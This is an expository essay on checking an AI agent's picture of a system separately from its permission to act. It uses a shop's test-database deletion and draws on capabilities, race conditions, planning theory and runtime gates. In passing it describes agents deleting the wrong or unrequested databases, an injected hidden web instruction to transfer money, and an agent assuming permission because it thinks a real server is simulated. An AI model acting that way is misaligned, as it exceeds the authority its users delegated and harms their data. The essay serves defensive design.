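# Checking an AI agent's picture of a system separately from its permission to act

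## Permission to act and knowledge of what is acted on

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that read or change systems outside the model, such as files, databases, mailboxes and customer accounts. When an agent is about to delete or send something, it may lack permission, or it may have permission but be mistaken about the system, for instance about which of two similar databases it is going to delete. Passwords, roles and approval prompts guard against unauthorised actions. They do much less to prevent mistakes about the system, because an agent with access to both databases can still delete the wrong one.

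In an invented case, an engineer at a small online shop tells an agent, "Delete the old test database." The shop's test account holds `orders-test-old`, which nobody has used since the spring, and `orders-test`, which the automated tests use every night. The shop also has a production account, whose databases hold real customers' orders.

### The agent loop and the places where a check can sit

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and most agents follow the same cycle. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer without requesting a tool call.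 In the shop, the agent would request a list of databases, read it, pick one, request its deletion and read the confirmation.

The model never touches the database. It writes a request for a deletion, and other software carries it out. Its information about the system also arrives as text. In Codex, one message describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, and another gives the current folder and the type of command line. Each new prompt normally contains the old one unchanged, so a list of databases fetched an hour ago is still there word for word, even if the databases have changed since. People who speak of an agent's "belief" about a system roughly mean what the model takes to be true, based on that text and its training.

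The model itself can do the check. The developer writes "make sure nobody uses the database before you delete it" into the instructions, and the model checks for users before it requests the deletion. This takes little effort and covers situations that nobody foresaw, but if the model skips the check, nothing stops the deletion.

The harness is a second place where permission can be decided. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation of the toolkit behind the coding agent Claude Code, describes rules that allow or deny particular tools and commands. It also describes hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message as the result of its call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using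 AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for deciding permission in the harness for each call, instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start. Controls in the harness do not always cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

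The last place to check is the system that the agent wants to change. The database service can verify the credential and refuse the request until the commit point, after which the data is gone. Only the service has direct access to the database's state at that moment, and it could apply a conditional write, a change that goes through only if the object still has a stated version or identity. But the service has no information about the engineer's request. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, illustrates the same difficulty with an automated grading program: the operating system can isolate the program but has no way to tell a right grade from a wrong one.

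### The two checks, and target binding

A *permission check* tests whether the agent may perform this action on this target for this person. Surapani and colleagues separate it from authentication, which establishes only who is calling. A valid login for the agent in the shop doesn't establish whether this deletion is within the authority the engineer delegated to it. A *grant*, a record of an approval or right that covers a stated action, would settle that.

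A *state check* tests whether the facts that the agent relies on are true of the system now. A five-word request can depend on many such facts, or *premises*, such as that only one database fits the description, that nobody uses it, and that it belongs to the test account. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort each premise by whether the agent's observations show it to be true, show it to be false, or leave it open. Open premises are easy to overlook. If the search tool returns only the first match, the agent sees one database whether one fits or two, so the premise that only one fits stays open even if it is true. A state check can therefore find nothing wrong without confirming the premise.

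The labelling rules in *HINTBench* (2026), a test set of agents' mistakes, show how the two checks differ. They file a case under the agent's goal if the user asked only for a comparison or a draft and the agent went on to delete or buy something. They file a case under state if a payment timed out, leaving the outcome unknown, and the agent arranged the shipment anyway. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that requests a backup, has the request time out, and deletes the database as though a copy existed. The engineer authorised the deletion, so the agent's error was to assume that the backup existed.

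*Target binding* is the step that turns a description such as "the old test database" into one identifier, such as `db-7041`. When this step goes wrong, the result is a *wrong-target action*, the right kind of action carried out on the wrong object or person. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) give the example of an agent that is asked to "email Alex about the launch" and correctly picks the email tool, but writes to the wrong Alex. They score the choice of tool and the choice of target separately, because scoring only the tool would count this as a success. They count a description as ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has used everything in the request and the records.

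No lookup can fully settle what the engineer meant by "old". *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes the general argument that a system can confirm afterwards whether a call went over budget but can only estimate a person's intent, because nobody can observe what a person is thinking. That is true, but it probably matters less here than it sounds, because the agent can ask, "Do you mean `orders-test-old`, last used in April?" A yes from an engineer who knows the databases is good enough for deleting one. Zhao and colleagues sensibly propose that the agent look when a read-only call can settle the premise and ask the user when none can.

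### Four cases

Suppose the shop's rule is that the agent may delete test databases when an engineer asks, but may never delete production ones. Permission and belief can then combine in four ways.

| Permitted? | Agent's belief | What happens | Which check would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | The agent deletes `orders-test-old`. The shop loses only what the engineer meant to lose. | Neither needs to |
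| Yes | False | The agent takes `orders-test` for the old database and deletes it. The nightly tests fail and their data is gone. | State check |
| No | True | The engineer asked only for a list of unused databases. The agent finds the right one and deletes it unasked. | Permission check |
| No | False | The agent takes a production database for a test one and deletes it. Customers' orders are gone. | State check; permission check only if it finds out for itself which account the database is in |

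The second row is a problem for anyone who relies on permissions, because the credential works, the rule allows the deletion, an engineer asked for a deletion, and the log shows no violation. In the third row, the agent's picture of the system is completely accurate, so better lookups would not help. A permission check that covers only the tool and the target would not help either. The check must also cover the engineer's request, because that is what makes this deletion wrong.

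The number of mistakes in the second row depends on how narrowly the grant is written. If the engineer approves deleting only `db-7041`, then deleting `orders-test` falls outside the grant, and the permission check catches an error that a rule about "test databases" would let through. The UT Austin slides recommend a design in which the agent prepares a request listing the exact targets, values and preconditions, a person approves it, and the software checks the request's digital fingerprint before anything runs. This helps, but it doesn't remove the need for a state check. Somebody still has to work out that the old test database is `db-7041`, and a person who approves the wrong identifier has granted permission for the wrong deletion.

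Some of an agent's false beliefs are harmless. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a stored record decision-critical if changing or removing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the action the agent proposes. Correcting the agent's count of the tables in `orders-test-old` most likely won't change its proposal to delete the database, but correcting a false belief about whether anybody uses the database should, so that belief is the one worth checking.

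### Why a false belief can pass a permission check

An agent's permission to act and its picture of the system depend on different things, so fixing one does not fix the other. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) builds this separation into the rules of a test for language models. In the test, an action can depend on evidential premises, that some fact holds, and on authorizational premises, that a grant permits the action. New evidence can restore an evidential premise but not a revoked grant. Likewise, an agent with a new credential may still not know which database it is acting on. The software company PocketOS lost data to an agent whose credential worked but whose picture of the system was wrong. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes the underlying gap as one between what an agent is allowed to do and what it should do.

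Permission and knowledge are connected because people write permissions that depend on facts. "May delete test databases", for example, applies only if the database is a test database. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define the standard form of such rules, attribute-based access control, in a guide for US federal agencies. The system compares attributes of the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings with a policy. For the shop, the relevant attribute of the database is a label, `environment: test`. Somebody typed that label, and perhaps nobody has looked at it since. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (2019) that confidence in an access decision depends on the accuracy, integrity and timely availability of the attributes.

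The last row of the table therefore offers less protection than it appears to. Two checks nominally protect the production database from the agent, but a single false belief can defeat both if the permission check takes the word "test" from the agent's own request. Both also fail if the permission check reads the label and the label is wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose stored notes record that a branch, a line of development in a shared code project, is unprotected, although the project has since protected it. Without any attacker's involvement, the outdated note leads the agent to propose overwriting the branch's history, which the agent believes is permitted but the project's policy now prohibits.

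An agent can also change the facts on which its own permission depends. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a task that allows an agent to replace deployed software or redirect traffic to a different version, but forbids serving unreviewed code to customers. Each change is acceptable on its own, but after the first, the system must refuse the second unless a review has taken place. A permission check based only on the rule, and not on what the agent has already done, will approve both.

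Finally, the two answers have to concern the same deletion. Suppose the engineer approves the removal of `db-7041` at 10:00, a colleague then renames two databases, and at 10:20 the agent deletes `orders-test-old` by name. The approval was genuine and the agent's lookup was accurate when it was made, but the agent deletes a database that neither one referred to. Security engineers call the interval in which this can happen the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*. The UT Austin slides recommend repeating the checks immediately before execution and stopping if the results differ, so that nobody applies an old approval to a new situation.

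### Where false beliefs come from

An agent can reason correctly from a false belief. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), which predates language-model agents, uses mathematical proof to check the decisions of a rescue robot. The proof can establish that if the robot believes a person is at a certain position, it will eventually intend to free that person. It does not establish that anyone is actually there. Improving the model's reasoning does not by itself solve this problem, and the solution depends on how the belief came to be false.

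The agent may have accurate information about the wrong target, such as when it mistakes `orders-test` for the database the engineer meant. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists situations that lead agents to exceed their instructions, including one where a similar or conspicuous item sits beside the one in scope. Tools can also cause the error. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examines agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, and attributes 26.3% of the failures in its collection to tools that supplied evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or not tied to the live target. This figure is a share of failures and doesn't measure how often such agents fail. In one pattern, the screenshot shows the right button but not which window is on top, and the click lands in another program. Showing the agent every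 candidate or asking the user helps against this source of error.

A fact may also be *stale*, meaning that it was true when the agent or somebody else recorded it but no longer is. For example, nobody had used `orders-test-old` when the agent looked, but a colleague then connected a sales report to it. Peng and colleagues point out that the usual safeguard, asking whether a record comes from a trustworthy source, does not detect this, because an authentic and unaltered record can still be out of date. The remedy is to check the system again as close to the commit point as possible.

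The hardest mistake to catch is a wrong idea of the whole environment. Suppose the agent's session is logged in to the production account, where somebody once copied `orders-test-old` and later began storing real invoices in the copy. The agent searches and finds exactly one match, with the right name and the label "test". Searching again just before deleting gives the same answer, because every lookup goes through the same wrong connection. Repeating the search therefore makes the agent more confident without exposing the mistake. A useful state check has to compare something outside the agent's picture, such as the account identifier, with a value that somebody fixed in advance. The same holds when an agent mistakes a real company's server for part of a simulated exercise, where believing that "none of this is real" can also lead it to assume it has permission to act.

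Several kinds of evidence bear on the two checks, and they can establish different things. Theory can prove that a check must fail when it lacks certain information, whichever model the developer uses. Inspecting products shows which actions a check covers, but not how many mistakes it catches. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one detail, such as whether a search lists a second record, and see how this affects the agent, though the tasks are usually invented. Incident reports prove that an error occurs in working systems, but they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Developers' own measurements come closest to giving a rate in ordinary use, but the developer decides what to count.

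## Earlier theory from computer security, planning and accident analysis

Programs with valid permissions were overwriting the wrong files long before language models had access to databases. The best-known case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

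Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open (SYSX)BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users may legitimately write there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL by name, but somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence. To notice this, somebody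 would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler is a deputy with authority from two sources, the user who runs it and its licence. It is meant to use the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it cannot specify which authority it is using when it requests a file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. With this command, a request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

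An AI agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. The shop's agent works for the engineer but may use its own credential, and it may take a database name from a file someone else wrote. The security company Semgrep predicts in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that agents will produce large numbers of confusable deputies, and it recommends Hardy's remedy.

### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. The compiler would need no file names, and the operating system would not have to look up anyone's rights. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

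Unix already has something close to this. When a program opens a file, it receives a *file descriptor*, a number that stands for the open file. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* apply the idea to Hardy's story by having a small launcher program with little authority open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't get a descriptor for the billing file by guessing a number, because descriptors come only from a parent process or from another program that explicitly passes one on.

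Capabilities remain contentious. Habitat Chronicles (2017) attributes some of the resistance to academic tribalism and to engineers' often healthy wariness of anything new. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems that use ordinary access rules. Hardy also warns that some systems added capabilities to their older mechanisms and got the disadvantages of both, which is a practical concern for anyone who wants to add them to an existing cloud service.

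Capabilities also don't stop a user from choosing the wrong object. Suppose a Tymshare user owns two files, `draft` and `results`, and means to send the debugging output to `draft` but passes the capability for `results`. The compiler correctly uses the authority it was given and overwrites the results. Likewise, an agent that holds capabilities for both of the shop's test databases can present the wrong one. The same mistake was possible in KeyKOS, the capability system that Hardy worked on, because it still had directories from which a user could pick the wrong entry.

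### Names that come to refer to something else

A program can choose the right object and still act on the wrong one if the reference changes meaning before the program uses it. Bishop and Dilger (1996) study this problem in Unix programs in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. They concentrate on what they call binding flaws, a type of time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in which the program wrongly assumes that a name still refers to the same object.

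A standard example is a program that runs with full system privileges and saves data to a file for an ordinary user. It should write only where that user could write, so it first asks the operating system whether the user may write to `/tmp/X`, and the operating system confirms that they may. Before the program opens the file, an attacker deletes it and creates a link with the same name that points to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file without having checked whether the user may write to it, and the user can now write to it. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

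Such an attack works only if the program leaves an interval between check and use and somebody can change what the name refers to during that interval. Whether a program leaves the interval depends largely on the kind of reference it uses. The system looks up a path name such as `/tmp/X` again each time it is used, whereas a file descriptor is tied to the file itself, and no other process can point it at a different one. The descriptor, which acts as a capability in Hardy's story, therefore also removes this interval.

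A path is only as reliable as its least reliable part. Bishop and Dilger write *w*(*I*, *o*) for the statement that an untrusted user can change what *o* refers to during the interval *I*, and prove that

*w*(*I*, *a*/*b*/*f*) = *w*(*I*, *a*) or *w*(*I*, *b*) or *w*(*I*, *f*).

Protecting the file `f` is therefore not enough if somebody can replace the directory `a` above it. Names in cloud systems work the same way. The name `orders-test-old` identifies a database only within an account, so if the agent's session switches to another account, the name refers to a different database even though nobody has changed either one.

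Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool that searches source code for such intervals, and ran it on the mail program sendmail. It reported 24 candidates. They checked these by hand and found that five were real, one of which let an attacker read other users' confidential files or mail. The next version of sendmail fixed that one with a command that works on a descriptor instead of a name. Bishop and Dilger also show that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this type.

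That work dealt with attackers, who have to change the system between a check and the action that relies on it. In the shop, a colleague can have the same effect by accident, by renaming a database while the agent waits for approval.

### Conditional writes

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has supported conditional writes for decades. A server can label the current version of a record with a tag, and a client that wants to change the record sends the tag back in a header called `If-Match`. If the record has changed since the client received the tag, the tags differ, and the server refuses the request with the error "412 Precondition Failed". Clients usually use this to stop two people from overwriting each other's edits. The header also accepts an asterisk in place of a tag, but the server then checks only that something exists at the address.

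Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, offers a similar protection for deletions. Each object has a name and a unique identifier, or UID. A new object can reuse a deleted object's name, but it gets a new UID. A deletion request can state the UID the object must have, the version, or both, and Kubernetes refuses the deletion if either doesn't match.

The choice of condition matters. Suppose the shop's database service also lets a deletion request include the identifier the database must have for the deletion to proceed.

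| Time | What happens | Database now called `orders-test-old` |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent finds the database, unused since spring, and the engineer approves its deletion | `db-7041` |
| 10:10 | A colleague deletes it, creates a new database under the same name and loads a week of work into it | `db-7388` |
| 10:20 | The agent requests the deletion | `db-7388` |

If the agent identifies the database only by name, it can check again at 10:20 and still delete the wrong one. A database called `orders-test-old` exists, it is in the test account, and the rule allows the agent to delete test databases. Every check passes, and the colleague loses a week of work. If the request requires the identifier to still be `db-7041`, the service compares it with `db-7388` and refuses. The agent then has to look again and ask the engineer, who might have been happy for it to delete the new database too,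 in which case the question was unnecessary.

A developer can easily spoil this protection by having the deletion tool look up the current identifier at 10:20 and use it in the condition. The condition will then almost always hold, and it will protect only against changes in the fraction of a second between the lookup and the deletion. The condition has to use the identifier from 10:00, because it identifies the database the engineer approved.

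An identifier also doesn't show whether the database's contents have changed. If the colleague had loaded the work into the old database instead of creating a new one, the identifier would still be `db-7041`. A condition on the version would catch this, provided that the service counts new data as a new version. Neither condition would catch a colleague who has connected a sales report that only reads from the database, since reading changes nothing. The premise that matters to the engineer is that nobody uses the database, and the shop would need a separate check for it.

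A conditional write also doesn't help if the agent had the wrong database from the start. If it chose `orders-test` at 10:00, and that database's identifier is, say, `db-6120`, the identifier will still be `db-6120` at 10:20, so the deletion will go through.

### Knowing which object fits the description

Researchers in automated planning studied this earlier step, the target binding. Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) starts with the example of a locked safe. A person who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe, even if they are physically able to make the right movements and know that dialling the combination would open it. Moore argues that almost all planning programs of the time missed this because they were designed as if they had all the relevant information about the situation.

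Moore wants a single principle to cover what an agent must know in order to act, rather than separate conditions such as "knows the combination" for opening a safe and "knows the number" for making a phone call. If an agent knows how to carry out a type of action in general, then to carry out a particular instance it must know what objects the action applies to. He points out that this was also true of the robots in AI research that moved toy blocks around. A robot told to move "my favorite block" back to its original position might not know which block or position was meant, just as a person might not know a safe's combination.

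Moore makes this exact by treating knowledge in terms of possible worlds. An agent knows something if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. A *rigid designator* is a term that picks out the same thing in all of those worlds. The string `11L-22R-33L` is one, but "the combination of the safe" is not, because the safe has different combinations in different worlds. An agent normally knows what a description refers to if it knows that the description and some rigid designator refer to the same thing. Moore then defines Can(*A*, *Act*, *P*), read as "*A* can achieve *P* by doing *Act*". For a simple action, this requires *A* to know what action *Act* describes and that doing it will bring about *P*.

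In the shop, `db-7041` works as a rigid designator and "the old test database" does not. If the agent can't tell whether the engineer means `db-7041` or `db-6120`, it doesn't know which action the request describes, even though it has the tool and the credential to delete either one. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes causal ability from epistemic ability. An agent has causal but not epistemic ability when one of its available actions guarantees the result but it doesn't know which one. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) give the example of an agent facing two doors, with a treasure behind one and a monster behind the other. Going through the door to the treasure would achieve the agent's goal, but it cannot carry out that plan because it doesn't know which door that is, and unlocking both doors would not help.

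The agent can still make a plan that begins with finding out. For two steps in sequence, Moore's rule is

Can(*A*, (*Act*₁; *Act*₂), *P*) if and only if Can(*A*, *Act*₁, Can(*A*, *Act*₂, *P*)).

The first step has to leave the agent able to take the second. A person who doesn't know the combination but has it written down can read it and then dial. The shop's agent can look up when each database was last used, or ask the engineer, and then delete.

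A lookup gives the agent this knowledge only if the agent understands what the result depends on. In Moore's example, someone who sees a red strip of litmus paper beside a liquid can tell that the liquid is acidic only if they know that somebody dipped the strip in it and that acid turns litmus red. Similarly, the agent that searched the wrong account read the result correctly but didn't know which account it described.

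Leora Morgenstern's *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987) developed Moore's approach further. Lochbaum's *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* restates her observations, among them that agents must be able to identify the parameters of their actions, and that they may know an action under only some of its descriptions. Whether a description identifies something depends on the purpose. Posting a letter to John's residence requires the postal address, but "the only yellow house on Cherry Street" may be more useful for visiting him. For the shop, this suggests that a name could be enough for an agent that reports a database's size, but not for one that is about to delete it. Lochbaum's formal theory leaves the decision about what is good enough to an "oracle function", a placeholder for an answer that somebody else has to supply.

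Moore's definition is also hard to apply to an agent that is confidently wrong. In his logic, nobody can know something false, so an agent that wrongly believes the old test database is `db-6120` lacks the knowledge that Can requires. The agent has no way to notice this, since it holds a valid identifier and can issue a well-formed request. For this reason, Lochbaum writes her conditions in terms of belief instead of knowledge, to allow for mistaken agents. As a result, an agent can meet all of her conditions for identifying the object and still act on the wrong one.

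A related mistake is to treat the expected result of an action as its actual result. In *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution*, Bacchus and Petrick explain that an agent has to infer what its actions would do while it is planning, then update its knowledge with what they actually did as it executes the plan. An agent skips this update if it deletes a database after its backup request timed out.

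### Controllers with a wrong model

Safety engineers encountered the same problem when studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that accident models should go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. She treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback from it, and chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the process. According to Thomas (2018), a process model contains the current state of the system, how that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among the system's variables.

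Accidents often occur when the controller's process model is incorrect, according to lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare. The notes list four types of unsafe control action: failing to give a command that safety requires, giving an unsafe command, giving a potentially safe command too early or too late, and stopping an action too soon or continuing it too long. The deletion at 10:20 belongs to the third type, since the same command would have been fine at 10:05.

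Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw. Thrust reversers help the plane brake on the ground but would be dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's software prevents pilots from activating them in flight. At Warsaw, the software treated the plane as still airborne after touchdown, partly because it was skidding on a film of water.

The software's rule was good and the pilots were entitled to brake, but the software applied the rule using a wrong model of the plane's state. A state check added to the agent can fail in the same way, because the check is itself a controller with a process model. Suppose the shop's check for unused databases reads a log of connections. If the log leaves out read-only connections, the check will approve the deletion of a database that people rely on. If the log includes the automatic test that connects to every database each minute to confirm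 it is running, no database will ever count as unused. Leveson's approach therefore focuses on feedback, meaning where the check gets its information, how old that information is, and how anyone would notice that it was wrong.

Leveson's framework is a way of analysing accidents and is still used. The word "often" in the MIT notes is not a measured rate. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

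### Two questions about one object

People who favour capabilities warn against separating designation (which object is meant) from authorization (who may use it). GNU's *confused deputy*, a short reference entry, describes Hardy's problem as a possible consequence of that separation. Checking an agent's picture of a system separately from its permission to act seems to make the same separation, and so to contradict this advice.

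Hardy's remedy is compatible with checking an agent's picture of a system separately from its permission to act. At Tymshare, the compiler got the name of the file from the user and the right to write to it from its licence, and nothing tied the two together. Hardy counts it as a sign of poor design that the system needed one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorise the writing. His remedy joins the right to the reference, but an agent can still check other facts about the object before using that reference. A capability for `db-7041` establishes that the agent may delete the database, but not that it is the one the engineer meant or that it is still unused.

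The warning does apply if each check looks up the object separately, because a state check on `db-7041` and a permission check on the name `orders-test-old` can then refer to different databases. Having two bindings causes this fault, which is the same kind as in Hardy's story.

For a job like this, the best solution is probably for the engineer to pick the old database and give the agent a capability to delete only that one. Someone who trusts capabilities might argue that this makes the second question unnecessary. But as with any narrow grant, the engineer can still pick the wrong database, and the capability remains valid if somebody starts using the database afterwards. This approach also works badly for a request such as "find the databases we no longer need and delete them", because the engineer doesn't yet know which ones they are.

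For that request, the shop could start the agent with a read-only capability. The agent searches, chooses `db-7041`, and records the account, the last use in April and the absence of connections as its reasons. The engineer sees the identifier and those reasons, and grants a capability to delete `db-7041` at its current version. At the commit point, the database service checks the identifier, the version and whether the grant is still in force. Recent work on language-model agents calls this commit-time authorization. If a colleague has replaced the database in the meantime, the service refuses the deletion, and the agent has no right to delete `db-7388`, whatever its name.

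## Formal models of the two checks for language-model agents

Two recent papers apply these older ideas to language-model agents. The first proposes a score that weighs trust in an agent's beliefs and plans against the risk of its next action. The second lists the evidence a system should have when it makes a change.

### A single score for trust and risk

Shi and colleagues' Belief-Intention-Permission framework divides an agent's work into three stages. Belief is the agent's picture of the world, which it builds from everything in its prompt. Intention is the plan it forms from that picture. Permission is the set of rights the system grants for carrying out the plan. A system typically fixes these rights when the agent logs in, but the quality of the agent's beliefs and plans changes as it works. If an agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page and adopts it as part of its task, its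 plan becomes less trustworthy, but the agent keeps all its rights. Shi and colleagues trace many kinds of attack to this mismatch.

The framework comes from a survey of published attacks and defences. The paper gives the number of works surveyed as more than 200 in the abstract, 87 in the introduction, 81 in the methods section and 102 or 104 in the appendix. The best figure is probably 81, because it comes from the main account of the method. The survey started with 248 records, removed about 64 that overlapped, and included 81 of the remaining 184. The count matters mostly for the paper's claim that existing defences concentrate on beliefs and plans and neglect authorization.

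To decide whether an action may go ahead, Shi and colleagues define a *safety margin ratio*, modelled on the engineering practice of building a structure to carry more than its expected load:

SMR = (*b* × *i*) / *r*

Here *b* is trust in the agent's belief, *i* is trust in its intention, and *r* is the risk of the action. If the ratio reaches an upper threshold, the agent acts without asking anyone. If it falls between the lower and upper thresholds, the user has to confirm. If it falls below the lower threshold, the system refuses.

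In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement on a web page contains text that tells the agent to transfer money but is too small for a person to notice. The agent reads the text with a confidence of 0.9, but unverified web content gets a trust value of 0.1, so *b* is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A bank transfer has little to do with browsing and the user has not confirmed it, so *i* is 0.3. The risk is 1.0, so the ratio is (0.09 × 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.027, far below the example's threshold of 1.5.

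But if trust scores stop at 1, as they do in the paper's examples, an action with a risk of 1.0 can't have a ratio above 1.0, so no amount of trust could have reached that threshold. In the paper's other worked example, an agent sends rapid simulated input to an app. The risk is 0.9, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.11, which is below the threshold of 1.2. In both examples the risk alone rules out unsupervised action. Always asking a person before a bank transfer is a sensible rule, but it doesn't require a trust estimate.

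Multiplying the two trust scores creates a different problem, because high trust in the intention can make up for a doubtful belief. The table applies the ratio to the shop, where an engineer has asked an agent to delete the old test database. All the numbers are invented. The risk of deleting a test database is 0.4, and the ratio must be at least 1.2 for the agent to act without asking.

| Case | *b* | *i* | Ratio | Combined score | Separate thresholds of 0.7 |
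|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has good evidence of which database the engineer means, and the engineer clearly asked for its deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.03 | Acts | Acts |
| The engineer clearly asked for a deletion, but the agent can't tell the two test databases apart | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | Acts | Stops |
| The agent knows which database is the old one, but the engineer may only have wanted a list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Acts | Stops |

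In the second case, the agent has an even chance of deleting the wrong database, but the combined score is high enough for it to proceed. The third case gets the same score for a different reason. The agent should ask "which one?" in the second case and "do you want me to delete it?" in the third, but the score doesn't distinguish them. Separate thresholds would stop the agent in both cases and show which question to ask.

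The product does limit how far one score can offset the other. Since *i* can't exceed 1, the ratio can reach a threshold θ only if *b* is at least θ × *r*. With the invented numbers above, the belief score must be at least 0.48. If the risk were 0.8, the belief score would have to be at least 0.96, which leaves almost no room for doubt. The problem is therefore worst for actions rated as moderately risky.

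However, a false belief can also lower the risk rating. Suppose deleting a production database has a risk rating of 0.8, and *b* × *i* is 0.5. The ratio is 0.625, so the agent may not act alone. If the agent mistakes the production database for a test one and the system accepts its description, the rating falls to 0.4 and the ratio rises to 1.25, so the agent may delete the production database on its own.

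The score *b* also doesn't measure whether a belief is true. In the bank example, it combines the agent's confidence in its reading with the trustworthiness of the source. An agent logged in to the wrong account would probably score close to 1 on both, since its list of databases comes from the service's own tool. The score helps recognise hostile text, but it can't replace a state check.

Another version of the paper has a stricter rule that bars the system from carrying out a high-risk action if the plan behind it cites a low-trust belief, so high trust in the plan can't offset low trust in the belief. That version also labels each belief with its age, which would help identify stale facts. Shi and colleagues describe the framework as a perspective for organising existing work rather than a rigid guide. That description seems right because the three stages are more useful than the arithmetic.

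### Predicting an agent and stopping it

The same paper argues that permissions set in advance can't make an agent safe. It supports this with a theorem that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt an action those permissions forbid.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. No procedure can answer this for every program. Suppose a perfect verifier of agents existed. For any program *M* and input *w*, we could instruct an agent to ignore everything else, simulate *M* on *w*, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if *M* stops. The verifier would have to classify this agent as unsafe exactly when *M* stops on *w*. It would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

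The proof works if agents can run arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show that permissions fail, because it is about what an agent will attempt, and a permission check determines what the system carries out. Suppose a gate blocks this agent from making the forbidden deletion. Nobody can say in advance whether the agent will ever request it, but the data survives either way.

The theorem rules out only a verifier that is right about every agent. A cautious verifier could approve only agents with no tool for deleting anything. It would reject many harmless agents but never approve one that can delete the database.

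Research on security monitors describes more precisely what a gate can do. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterises the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a system as it runs. According to Basin's (2012) summary, such policies must be *safety properties*. Roughly, this means that the sequence of actions determines whether a run complies, and that nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run. "Never delete a production database" is such a policy if the gate can reliably identify production databases. Policies that depend on earlier actions also qualify, such as a rule against sending customers to new software before somebody has reviewed it.

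Shi and colleagues object that systems that judge each action in its context can miss a harmful plan. For example, an agent may list some files, which is harmless, and then delete them. They argue that judging the first step would require the system to predict all the later ones, which leads back to the halting problem. But a gate can allow the listing and refuse the deletion, so it doesn't have to detect the plan when the agent lists the files.

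Their argument is stronger for intent. The agent's actions don't show whether an instruction came from the engineer or a hostile document, or which database the engineer meant. A gate can enforce "delete only `db-7041`", but it can't enforce "delete only what the engineer meant" unless someone turns that into a condition it can test.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out conditions that a gate can test. It defines *commit-time authorization*, under which a system may make a lasting change only if complete and current evidence justifies that exact change at the commit point. The paper appeared in July and has since been substantially revised.

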